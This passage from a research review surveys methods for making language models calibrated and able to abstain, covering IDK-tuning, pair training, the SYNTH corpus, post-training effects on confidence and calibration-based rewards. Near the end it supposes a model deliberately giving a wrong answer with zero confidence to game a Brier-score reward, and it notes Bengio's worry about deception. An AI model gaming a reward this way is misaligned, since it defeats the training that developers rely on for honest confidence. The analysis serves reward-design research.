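If the model gives every candidate date the same probability, the correct date ties for the highest, so λ is zero and training doesn't push the model toward IDK. Real probabilities are rarely that even, so this probably matters little in practice.

A more serious problem is that the loss reacts to any failed prediction, whether or not the model lacks knowledge. Hundreds of names could follow "She named her dog" in a story, so the arithmetic is much the same as for the birthday. The same confusion between ignorance and variety affects any single set of next-token probabilities. Cohen and colleagues accept that their objective may not suit every token and suggest applying it only to some, such as names. When they tested the model on summarization, they had to ignore the IDK token because it was likely to appear somewhere in a long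 text.

### Fewer errors, and sometimes fewer right answers

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on BERT, the Pythia models (70 million to 2.8 billion weights) and Mistral-7B (7 billion weights). Mistral's extra training used about 1 billion tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text. They tested the models on factual questions that GPT-4 had rephrased as sentences to complete.

Their measures are close to coverage and risk. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, or one minus the risk. Recall is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The results for Mistral on two sets of questions were as follows:

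| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | TriviaQA F1 | PopQA precision | PopQA recall | PopQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Same extra text, ordinary loss | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| Threshold on token probability | 70.4 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 58.8 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 40.3 | 29.0 | 33.7 |
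| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| IDK-tuning | 72.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

The second row rules out the possibility that the model simply learned more facts from the extra text.

On TriviaQA, the IDK-tuned model left about 28% of the questions unanswered with no net loss of right answers. Semantic entropy did almost as well without any training. Its F1 was 59.4, against 60.6 for IDK-tuning. The version that Cohen and colleagues used gives an answer only if more than half of the sampled answers share a meaning. The main practical difference is that semantic entropy needs several samples for every question, while IDK-tuning needs one round of training.

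On PopQA, IDK-tuning eliminated many more wrong answers than right ones, although F1 fell from 35.5 to 32.5. Out of every 100 questions, the original model got 35.5 right and 64.5 wrong, while the IDK-tuned model got 20.5 right and about 5.7 wrong. Under the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues, losing 15 right answers to avoid almost 59 errors is worthwhile at any threshold above about 0.2, which corresponds to a penalty of a quarter of a point per error.

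PopQA also allows a fairer comparison with the added methods, because three methods kept almost the same number of right answers. With about 20.5 right answers per 100 questions, the probability threshold gave 11.3 wrong ones, semantic entropy 9.3 and IDK-tuning 5.7. So IDK-tuning was better than the best methods that leave the model unchanged, though not by a wide margin.

### Size, and the collapse of the smallest models

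Recall and F1 rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, while precision rose only slightly. This is weak evidence that larger models are better at learning when to abstain, because they already know more answers, which raises recall whatever the method does, and because the largest model, Mistral, comes from a different family. A manual check of 200 failures per model gives more relevant evidence. IDK-tuning had replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 18.5% of Pythia-70M's failures, compared with 9% of Mistral's. Mistral was also more likely to abstain in words, with replies such as "unknown" (16% of failures, compared with 7.5% for Pythia-70M).

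In the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 million and 160 million weights, recall collapsed. The initial probability of the new IDK token was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. This made the −log p(IDK) term in the loss enormous, and the resulting updates damaged the models' other predictions. At the worst point, none of the 160-million-weight model's predictions were correct. Both models recovered only partly. The 410-million-weight model also started with a probability for IDK below 5 × 10⁻⁹, but this was large enough to keep training stable.

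Cohen and colleagues think a better starting value for the token might prevent the collapse. If they are right, the collapse was a numerical problem and doesn't show that small models are unable to learn abstention.

### What happens before and after IDK-tuning

IDK-tuning is built in under the strict sense because it adds an output unit, and under the wide sense because it comes before post-training. But it was applied only after all the models had finished ordinary pretraining, and *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) lists a method of this kind under fine-tuning.

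Cohen and colleagues started with pretrained models because training competitive ones from scratch would have cost too much, and because the formula for λ relies on the rough calibration that a pretrained model already has. Early in training, a model has learned little more than which words are common, so it would usually give the correct token a far lower probability than the top one. The formula would then move nearly half of the target probability to IDK at most positions. Perhaps a developer could avoid this by phasing in the new loss gradually, but Cohen and colleagues left training from scratch to future work.

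It is also unclear whether the model keeps using IDK after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example requests and replies. Cohen and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers can fine-tune a model that has already learned to express uncertainty, but they didn't test one after such fine-tuning. Thousands of example replies that always contain an answer could easily teach the model never to use IDK. To find out, someone would have to give an IDK-tuned model and its original the same instruction tuning and compare how they abstain.

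A follow-up with the same first author, *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025), doesn't fill this gap, because no model in it had gone through both IDK-tuning and instruction tuning. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right. They tested the IDK-tuned Mistral and instruction-tuned versions of other models, and concluded that both kinds of training make the probes more accurate. The evidence for IDK-tuning is mixed. When they used the best layer for each of 16 datasets, the probes did better on the IDK-tuned Mistral than on the original in only seven, and their average accuracy was slightly lower (67.3% against 68.9%).

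The position of the token may matter too. In IDK-tuning it takes the place of the answer, so the model has to choose between answering and abstaining before it has written anything. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) adds a similar token by fine-tuning and reports better results when the token comes at the end of the answer than at the beginning. The two methods differ in many other ways, but a model can plausibly assess an answer better after writing it.

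### Training on pairs of answers

To separate ignorance from variety, a model needs training data in which the two look different. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of independent answers to each question. The model is trained to predict both answers, and it sees the first while predicting the second. Johnson and colleagues compare this to an exam, where a student who benefits from looking at a neighbor's paper didn't know the answer.

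Suppose the training data contain many questions like the earlier ones about Hispaniola and the invented chemist Mara Velt, each answered by two reliable people. The two people will always agree about birthplaces, but only half the time about islands that two countries share. A model can learn both patterns without knowing anything about Velt.

After training, the system writes an answer y and calculates its probability twice, first in the ordinary way and then with y already filled in as the other person's answer. Johnson and colleagues define the confidence as the ratio:

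confidence = p(y) / p(y again, given y)

| | Hispaniola | Velt |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Haiti" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of "Haiti" after seeing "Haiti" | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Confidence | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The ordinary probabilities are identical, but the confidence is 1.0 for Hispaniola and 0.5 for Velt. This stage doesn't require a second person, because the model's own guess serves as the other answer.

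Johnson and colleagues prove that this works for any network whose predictions about pairs are calibrated. If the system withholds every answer with confidence below 0.95, the people in the training data would never have given at most 5% of the answers it does give. They also prove that calibration on pairs is equivalent to what they call second-order calibration, in which the model correctly estimates how far its probabilities are likely to be from the true ones. Such a model would assign a 50% chance of heads both to a coin known to be fair and to a coin biased in an unknown direction, but it would estimate a larger error for the second coin.

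Their image experiment compares training on pairs with several of the redesigned networks from the previous section. More than 50 people had labeled each image, and the networks had to predict what share of them chose each label and how large the error in that prediction would be. The gap between estimated and actual squared error was 0.018 for an ordinary network trained on pairs, 0.039 for an ensemble of eight networks, 0.056 for an epistemic neural network and 0.377 for an evidential one. Training a distance-aware network on pairs reduced the gap to 0.009.

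When Johnson and colleagues made the task harder by scrambling part of each image and adding classes, the ensemble's actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimate of that error stayed at 0.014. The networks in the ensemble had the same weakness, so they agreed even when they were wrong. The estimates from pair training rose along with the actual error.

The language experiment is much further from real use. Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million weights from scratch on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π", paired with randomly chosen true replies such as "That's an even number". Early digits came up more often, so the model learned those and not the later ones. It usually gave slightly fewer false replies than its confidence implied. Filtering by confidence kept more replies, with fewer falsehoods among them, than filtering by token probability.

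There were exceptions. For digit 2,506, which the model hadn't learned, it gave "That's an even number" a sensible confidence of 0.53, but it gave "Sure, that's six" 0.25, although a blind guess at a digit has only about a one in ten chance of being right. A few malformed replies got confidences in the thousands, although in theory they can't exceed 1. Calibration over pairs of whole sentences is a demanding assumption, and even this small model didn't fully meet it.

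For a large language model, the bigger obstacle is the data. The web rarely provides two independent answers to exactly the same prompt, and two pages that copied the same source would agree even if the source was wrong. The method also measures the model's uncertainty about how its sources would answer, so a misconception that everyone shares would get full confidence. Johnson and colleagues suggest that developers could collect pairs for fine-tuning instead. That would cost less, but the result would no longer count as built in under the wide sense.

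### Abstention in the text from the start

The closest thing to abstention throughout pretraining is SYNTH, a training corpus from the company PleIAs and several universities. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the corpus, which contains almost 80 billion tokens of text that language models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Like Scientist AI's converted records, SYNTH changes the data and keeps the transformer. But its text consists of questions, reasoning and answers, so models trained on it can hold a conversation without separate post-training.

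In the part of the corpus that teaches facts, 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, for example because they are absurd or ambiguous. The researchers included these because a model that sees only answerable questions would learn to answer everything. The written reasoning also contains special symbols that mark individual claims as certain or uncertain.

Unlike the signal in IDK-tuning, these labels come from a model that had the relevant Wikipedia passage in its input when it wrote the reasoning. That model had no information about which facts a future model would fail to memorize. A model trained on SYNTH therefore has to generalize the behavior from flawed questions to reasonable ones that are beyond its knowledge.

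There is some evidence that SYNTH models abstain more often on subjects missing from their training articles. The largest has 13 billion weights and uses about 1 billion of them for each token. It abstained on 20% of subjects from its training articles and on 67% of 600 subjects from other Wikipedia articles. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses a similar number of weights per token, abstained on only 7% of those 600 subjects, although its training data probably covered more of them. The SYNTH model's answers were less reliable on unfamiliar subjects. Of the claims that the researchers could check against Wikipedia, 62% were right, compared with 82% for familiar subjects.

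The symbols were less informative. The researchers sorted replies by whether certain or uncertain symbols dominated the reasoning, then measured the share of stated facts that Wikipedia supported:

| Model size | Mostly "certain" | Mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The smallest model's symbols carried no information about accuracy, though the model stated slightly fewer facts when the symbols were mostly "uncertain". The larger models were more accurate on average when their symbols were mostly "certain", but the gap didn't grow steadily with model size, and a difference between two averages falls well short of calibration. Even when the largest model's symbols were mostly "certain", a user could expect Wikipedia to support only half of its claims.

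It is hard to tell which part of the corpus produced the abstention. When the researchers retrained the 600-million-weight model without any of the written reasoning, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 9.1 points, but this change removed the symbols along with everything else in the reasoning. A more useful comparison would be a model trained without the 20% of questions that call for a refusal or hedge, but they don't report one. They also fine-tuned the 600-million-weight model on telecommunications, but they measured its knowledge of the subject and not whether it still abstained, so SYNTH, too, leaves open whether abstention survives fine-tuning.

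*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) does vary the share of abstention examples, but it does so while teaching 150 new facts to an already trained model, Llama-3.1-8B. As the share rose from 10% to 50%, the model abstained nearly 53% more and its accuracy on general questions fell by 6.2%. We can't tell from these two figures whether the trade-off is as good as it looks, because they don't show how many of the new abstentions replaced wrong answers.

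### Vempala's caution

Santosh Vempala, who worked on the proofs about hallucination with Kalai, told IBM's online publication Think that developers could penalize "I don't know" less than a wrong next token during pretraining, but that this might have other undesirable effects. He said "it is unclear if such a change in the objective might reduce overall performance". Nobody fully understands why the ordinary loss is so good at producing models that can write whole documents.

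The IDK-tuning results are only partly reassuring. Mistral's summaries got slightly worse, by 0.1 to 0.3 points on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries, and its ordinary predictions on The Pile also got very slightly worse. But Mistral had already learned to write under the ordinary loss, and Vempala's worry is about models that haven't. The two smallest Pythia models collapsed, which shows that a reasonable-looking change to the loss can go badly wrong.

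Pair training on text and SYNTH both keep the ordinary loss and change only the training data, so his objection applies less directly to them. But models trained on SYNTH learn little beyond the articles it was built from, and they do much worse on tests of broad knowledge than Qwen3-0.6B, a web-trained model of similar size. The researchers also had to engineer behaviors such as refusal by hand, and they suggest that training on ordinary text at scale might produce some of these anyway.

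## What ordinary pretraining supplies and post-training changes

The researchers who built SYNTH suspected that enough ordinary text would teach a model some of the behavior they had engineered by hand, and there is good evidence that it does teach calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that agreement among a base model's repeated answers to a question is usually a well-calibrated measure of confidence, although nobody trained the models for this. Post-training often damages this calibration, though how much depends on the method.

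### Why predicting text tends to produce calibration

Take all the trivia questions on which 70% of a base model's sampled answers have the same meaning. Suppose that this majority answer is right for only 60% of the questions. A simple correction would improve the model's predictions: scale down every wording of the majority answer until their total probability is 60%, and scale up everything else. When the majority answer is right, the correction raises the loss by ln(0.7/0.6), or about 0.15. When it is wrong, the loss falls by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. The average change is

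0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

so the loss falls by 0.023 per answer. Pretraining searches for ways to lower the loss, so it should find this one. The benefit shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller, however. If the model were 62% confident and 60% accurate, the correction would lower the loss by only 0.0008, so the argument predicts approximate calibration at best.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this into a chain of three claims, which have different levels of support:

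1. A model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. They prove this for any model, any set of questions and any way of grouping answers.
2. Base models don't leave easily learned corrections unused. This is an assumption, although an earlier theorem about simpler families of networks supports it.
3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can predict, before writing anything, how its own answers will be distributed. They prove only that a small circuit could compute the correction from such predictions. Whether training would find that circuit is a conjecture.

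The third claim is needed because a language model can only change its answer one token at a time. Suppose a model answers "Paris" 70% of the time and "Rome" 30%, and may start with "Paris", "Rome" or "It's". To bring Paris down to 60%, it must multiply the probability of "Paris" as the first token by 0.86 and that of "Rome" by 1.33. It should leave the probability of "It's" unchanged, because the answer is still open after that word, and make the correction at the next token. The network therefore needs a running estimate of how likely its final answer is to be Paris, but it doesn't need an estimate of whether Paris is correct.

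The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It doesn't predict calibration for long calculations, because a model usually can't predict the result before working through them. It also doesn't cover training on rewards or preferences, because that training doesn't minimize the prediction loss. Supervised fine-tuning on example replies does minimize that loss, so it needn't harm calibration in the same way.

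### Base models, instruct models and step-by-step answers

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with half a billion to about 70 billion weights. They tested both base models and instruct models, which developers have post-trained to follow instructions. The questions came from four collections: grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, trivia, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier GPT models.

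Each prompt contained five examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a complete sentence, or, for mathematics questions only, step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group was the model's confidence, and the model counted as right if that group's answer was correct.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered with a phrase or sentence, including those with under a billion weights. This means that a model gives many different answers to questions it mostly gets wrong. Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. For example, on competition mathematics, the base version of Mistral-7B v0.3 had a calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) of about 0.02 both when it answered with a phrase and when it answered with a sentence. The errors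 were between 0.115 and 0.211 when the base model reasoned step by step and when the instruct model answered in any style.

The instruct version of Qwen3-8B had an error as high as 0.947 on the same problems. A model has to be almost certain and almost always wrong to get such a value, so requiring an immediate answer to a hard problem, or the way the researchers extracted the answers, probably contributed as much as post-training did.

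Comparing three versions of the original Mistral-7B helps isolate the training stage responsible for miscalibration. The first is the base model, the second has had supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, and the third has had the same fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This matches the theory, but the comparison covers only one line of models and can't separate the effect of DPO's loss from that of its preference data.

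With step-by-step reasoning, base models became underconfident on both mathematics collections, while instruct models were underconfident on grade-school problems but overconfident on competition problems. To see how underconfidence can arise, suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong ones. The most common answer is right, but the model's confidence in it, measured by its share of the attempts, is only 60%. If many problems are like this, the model is underconfident because its most common answer is right nearly every time.

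This underconfidence depends on choosing the answer by a vote among the 50 attempts. A user who saw only one attempt would get a right answer 60% of the time, as the agreement implied. The base models' reasoning therefore didn't necessarily make the confidence wrong for someone who reads a single reply.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether models can predict their own answers. They added a small set of trainable weights to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained these weights to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the original model's answers. Calibration was good where this prediction succeeded and poor where it failed, which happened with step-by-step reasoning and with the smallest model answering in sentences. The test covers one family of models and one collection of questions, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct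 answers. Still, because it predicts calibration without an answer key, it tests the theory more strictly than comparing base and instruct models does.

These results also help explain why image classifiers varied so much in the earlier studies. Language model developers watch the loss on text held back from training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers care mostly about the number of errors, so they often continue training after the loss on new images starts to rise. If this explanation is right, the stopping point matters more than the network's design.

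The calibration holds for questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

### Following one model through post-training

Developers usually apply several kinds of post-training in sequence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) follows an 8-billion-weight model based on Llama 3.1 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is correct. By its measure, the rate of confident errors reached 3.83% after the last stage, 13.7 times the base model's rate and 37% higher than the rate after DPO. These ratios imply rates of about 0.28% for the base model and about 2.8% after DPO, so most of the increase came before the reinforcement learning.

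Chat models write longer replies than base models, which makes their sentence probabilities hard to compare. The study therefore also measured the entropy of the first token alone and found that its probabilities became more concentrated at every stage.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) examines only reinforcement learning. It reports that training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for correct answers raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and reduced the variance of that confidence from 0.006 to about 0.001. The model got better at reasoning, but it became nearly as confident in its mistakes as in its right answers. The tests used only 30 problems, from one year of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

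Other studies show that post-training doesn't always make a model less reliable. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) examined OLMo 3, whose developers published versions from each training stage. DPO increased the number of claims supported by sources and the number of refusals, and reinforcement learning then further raised the share of supported claims. These results measure accuracy and caution, not calibration, so the model could still have become more overconfident.

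*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well a model's average token probability ranks its outputs by quality, on a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. Supervised fine-tuning raised this score from 0.09 to 0.37 for translation and from 0.06 to 0.35 for questions about a supplied passage, but barely changed it for grade-school mathematics (from 0 to 0.02). Supervised training can make confidence more informative, at least on the task used for training.

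### Three methods on one backbone

Post-training methods are hard to compare fairly when they are applied one after another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first used supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions from a stronger model, and the second used reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token. Because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, the experiment compares the effects of further post-training rather than changes from a base model.

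They measured confidence from the k most probable next tokens:

confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log p(token)

The average negative log probability, with every token weighted equally, increases as the probabilities become more concentrated. With two tokens, an even split gives 0.69 and a 98% to 2% split gives 1.97, because the unlikely token has a very low log probability.

The table shows averages over four sets of math problems. AUROC measures how well the model's confidence before any reasoning separates the problems it went on to solve from those it didn't. The last two columns give the accuracy of voting among many sampled solutions, using either all of them or only the most confident 10%.

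| Version | AUROC before reasoning | All solutions vote | Most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, a model's confidence was a poor guide to how hard a problem was but the best guide to which finished solutions were right. After distillation, confidence was a good guide to difficulty but a poor one to correctness. After supervised fine-tuning, it was most useful for deciding which weak solutions to abandon partway through. When Li and colleagues used it this way to cut the token budget to 30%, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 18.8% to 26.9%.

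Reinforcement learning seems to have reversed the confidence signal without erasing it. The AUROC is 0.320, but treating low confidence as a sign of a correct answer would give 0.680, which is higher than the distilled model's 0.644. On the largest collection, with 500 problems, the same reversal would give 0.745. This doesn't help a user who can't tell which signals are reversed.

The relationship between confidence and correctness also changes over the course of a solution. The distilled model is more confident in correct solutions early on, but later becomes more confident in incorrect ones. In the model trained with rewards, confidence levels for correct and incorrect solutions are indistinguishable at first and diverge later. Li and colleagues propose PosConf, which measures confidence only in the part of each solution where it is reliable, such as the last 40% for the reward-trained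 model. With this method, a vote among that model's most confident 5% of solutions reached 63.5% accuracy, compared with 57.4% when all solutions voted.

They chose these intervals by looking at the 2024 AIME, which was also one of the test sets. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 44.0%, so that choice doesn't explain the improvement. But the 2025 AIME has only 30 problems, and it accounts for more than half of the average gain. For the distilled model, PosConf still did worse than an ordinary vote. The method is also hard to use for stopping early, because it defines position as a fraction of the finished solution's length, which nobody knows while the model is still writing.

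### Copying certainty from a teacher with the answers

In some distillation methods, the teacher is a copy of the student that is shown the solution. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this teaches the student unjustified certainty. Suppose a model solves a problem in three of ten attempts. The teacher, which sees the solution, is nearly always right and writes "Confidence: 1.0". The student learns to write the same, although its confidence without the solution should be 0.3. The paper proves that the student can't work out the teacher's chance of success from the question alone, and that the student's best estimate of that chance is its own success rate.

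Their measurements only partly support this account. They tested two distillation methods with two instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo 3, on science questions and software tool use. They conclude that distillation worsens overconfidence, and average stated confidence did rise in all eight comparisons. But accuracy rose more, so the gap between the two shrank every time. The largest drop was Qwen's on science questions, from 58.7 percentage points to 12.9.

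The clearest damage was to the ranking of answers. After one of the methods, Qwen was strictly more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one in only 8.5% of pairs on the tool tasks, down from 39.6%. This measure counts ties as failures, and Qwen's average confidence was 0.996, so most pairs were probably ties at or near 1.0. But on science questions, the figure rose from 30.7% to 38.7%.

Their fix, CaOPD, replaces the stated confidence in the training target with the fraction of the model's own attempts that were correct, and leaves the rest of the solution unchanged. In the example above, the model would learn to write 0.3 after its answer. About eight attempts per question were enough. Applied to the same distillation method, CaOPD lowered Qwen's ECE from 0.486 to 0.266 on science questions and from 0.321 to 0.228 on tool tasks. Accuracy rose slightly on both.

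On the tool tasks, Zhang and colleagues stress that average confidence came within 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. But the ECE was 0.228, so confidence was much too high on some answers and much too low on others, and these errors cancelled out in the average. The method also needs a way to check the model's attempts, so, like other rewards, it is hard to use on questions without known answers.

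They also trained Qwen on tool tasks and then on science questions. Ordinary distillation ended with an ECE of 0.513 on the science questions, and CaOPD ended with 0.126. But CaOPD continued to correct the confidence targets during the second round. The result shows that a developer can maintain calibration by training for it at every stage. It doesn't show whether calibration would last through a later stage that didn't train for it.

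### Where stated confidence and entropy disagree

If post-training mostly changes what a model reports, other signals in the finished model may still reveal its uncertainty. Mason and Anand, whose theorems concern what a supervisor can learn from text alone, also measured two such signals. They asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. The models were moderately confident about facts they got right and most confident about plausible details they made up, such as those of a syndrome that doesn't exist. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one only about a third of the time.

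They report that this inversion appears in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so post-training can't be its only cause. Stating one's confidence is a separate task from predicting answers, and the argument for calibration doesn't cover it. The mix of questions also matters, because the inversion would probably be weaker on a test with fewer plausible inventions.

The entropy of the token probabilities was more informative. On 200 questions, half of them answerable and half about such things as invented people and future events, it reached an AUROC of 0.757 across four instruction-tuned models. Mason and Anand then used it to choose which replies to verify, and replaced any fabrication they found with an abstention. With no checking, 75.8% of the replies were acceptable. Checking the 20% ranked most suspicious by entropy raised this to 86.7%, compared with 82.8% when they ranked replies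 by word count. With a budget of 30%, entropy was still only slightly better, at 90.2% compared with 87.6%, a difference of about five replies in 200.

It fails in several situations:

- Invented citations have lower entropy than real ones. A model can easily write "Smith et al., 2024", while the details of an actual article are harder to recall.
- Some other fabrications also have low entropy, because a model can be decisive about something false.
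- Entropy shows less the more often a model honestly abstains, because a trained "I don't know" also has low entropy.

Mason and Anand explain the inversion of stated confidence by saying that models invent fluently and hesitate over obscure facts. Their measurements are more convincing than this explanation, which fits the citations but predicts the wrong result for entropy on their other questions, where inventions had higher entropy.

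### Features for familiar names

Entropy is computed from the output layer, but researchers can also look for uncertainty in the hidden states, which may contain information that doesn't appear in the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an example involving information in the prompt rather than uncertainty. Over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 model's accuracy at recalling this information fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a probe reading it from the hidden states showed no clear trend. This suggests that training can affect how a model uses information more than what information it has, though the lack of a clear trend doesn't prove that the information was unchanged.

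Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal much closer to abstention. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features that are often easier to interpret. Some features were active when the model recognized a name as one it could recall facts about, and others when it didn't. Strengthening the features for unrecognized names made a model refuse questions about people it could recall facts about, and strengthening the features for recognized names made it invent facts about people it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

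The autoencoders were trained on the base model, yet the features they found also controlled refusals in the chat version. This is good evidence that the model learns to recognize familiar names during pretraining and that chat training later connects this recognition to refusing. It makes sense that pretraining would produce it, because a name's familiarity helps predict the text that follows.

Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, the model declines to answer by default, and "known entity" features suppress that default. A question about a famous chemist would switch the default off, but one about the invented chemist Mara Velt would not. Anthropic suggested that hallucinations often happen when the default is switched off by mistake, for instance when a name is familiar but the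 model has learned little else about the person.

The default to decline probably comes from post-training, because little in ordinary text would train a base model to refuse by default. Outside researchers can't check this inference, since Anthropic hasn't released a base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The recognition features could well come from pretraining, as they seem to in Gemma.

Whether a model recognizes a name is only a rough guide to whether it knows the facts about it. The same forum post describes a small Gemma model that, when asked in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, even though its features for recognizing the tower worked normally. Another post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, warns that finding a feature with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. The steering experiments provide that evidence for entity recognition,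 but most probe results lack such a test.

### Keeping and reporting uncertainty

These findings weaken one of the main reasons for redesigning the network. An ordinary transformer can learn calibrated probabilities from ordinary text, and it can represent whether a name is familiar. When its chat version invents a biography, this may be at least partly because post-training changed those probabilities, or because no step turns them into "I don't know". Developers could address both problems without adding layers, for example by training the model to state confidence that matches its own success rate, as CaOPD does.

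The evidence supports Bengio's complaint about rewards fairly well, because preference training and rewards for correctness caused much of the measured damage. But it suggests changing the last stage of training, and starting again from scratch would need a different justification, such as his worry about deception.

This argument has a gap because the studies of calibration and of internal features used different models and questions. None of them followed one set of questions from a base model to its chat version and checked whether the hidden states still encoded the uncertainty for each newly overconfident answer. If they did, developers would only need to improve how the model reports it, but if post-training had erased it, they would have to preserve it during training.

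The base models' calibration also comes from questions with one right answer, so it doesn't help distinguish Hispaniola's two right answers from a guess about Mara Velt's birthplace. A feature that detects familiar names might, since Hispaniola is well known and Velt isn't, but it wouldn't flag a guess about a famous person's birthday if the model had never learned the date.

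## What training and checks added afterwards achieve

If post-training makes models overconfident mainly through what it rewards, the most direct remedy is to improve the reward. Developers can also fine-tune an overconfident model on examples of accurate confidence, and users can state the penalty for an error in the prompt or use an outside check to withhold doubtful answers. None of these methods requires a new network or new pretraining.

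### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to reason, answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With z equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = z − (q − z)²

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only whether the answer is right, so a lucky guess scores as high as a known answer. The added term, the Brier score, subtracts the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 0.2, a wrong answer loses only 0.04.

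If the model's chance of being right is p, its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p, so the model scores highest by stating its true chance of being correct, which gives an average score of p². With a 60% chance, it scores 0.36 on average by stating 0.6 and 0.20 by claiming certainty. If better reasoning raises the chance to 80%, stating 0.8 scores 0.64, so higher accuracy still raises the score.

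If a model were rewarded only for the accuracy of its stated confidence, it could get a perfect Brier score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Under RLCR, that answer gets a reward of 0, which is never more than the expected reward of p² for an honest answer with probability p of being right. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so the model would get a higher reward for being wrong on purpose.

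RLCR is closely related to the marking scheme of Kalai and colleagues. One version of that scheme gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a model answers whenever its confidence q exceeds t, its score averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1 and then doubled is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for all thresholds at once, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain, because answering with honest confidence never has a negative expected reward. Someone still has to apply a threshold.

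Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six unfamiliar question sets.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
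|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary rewards, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary rewards, second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

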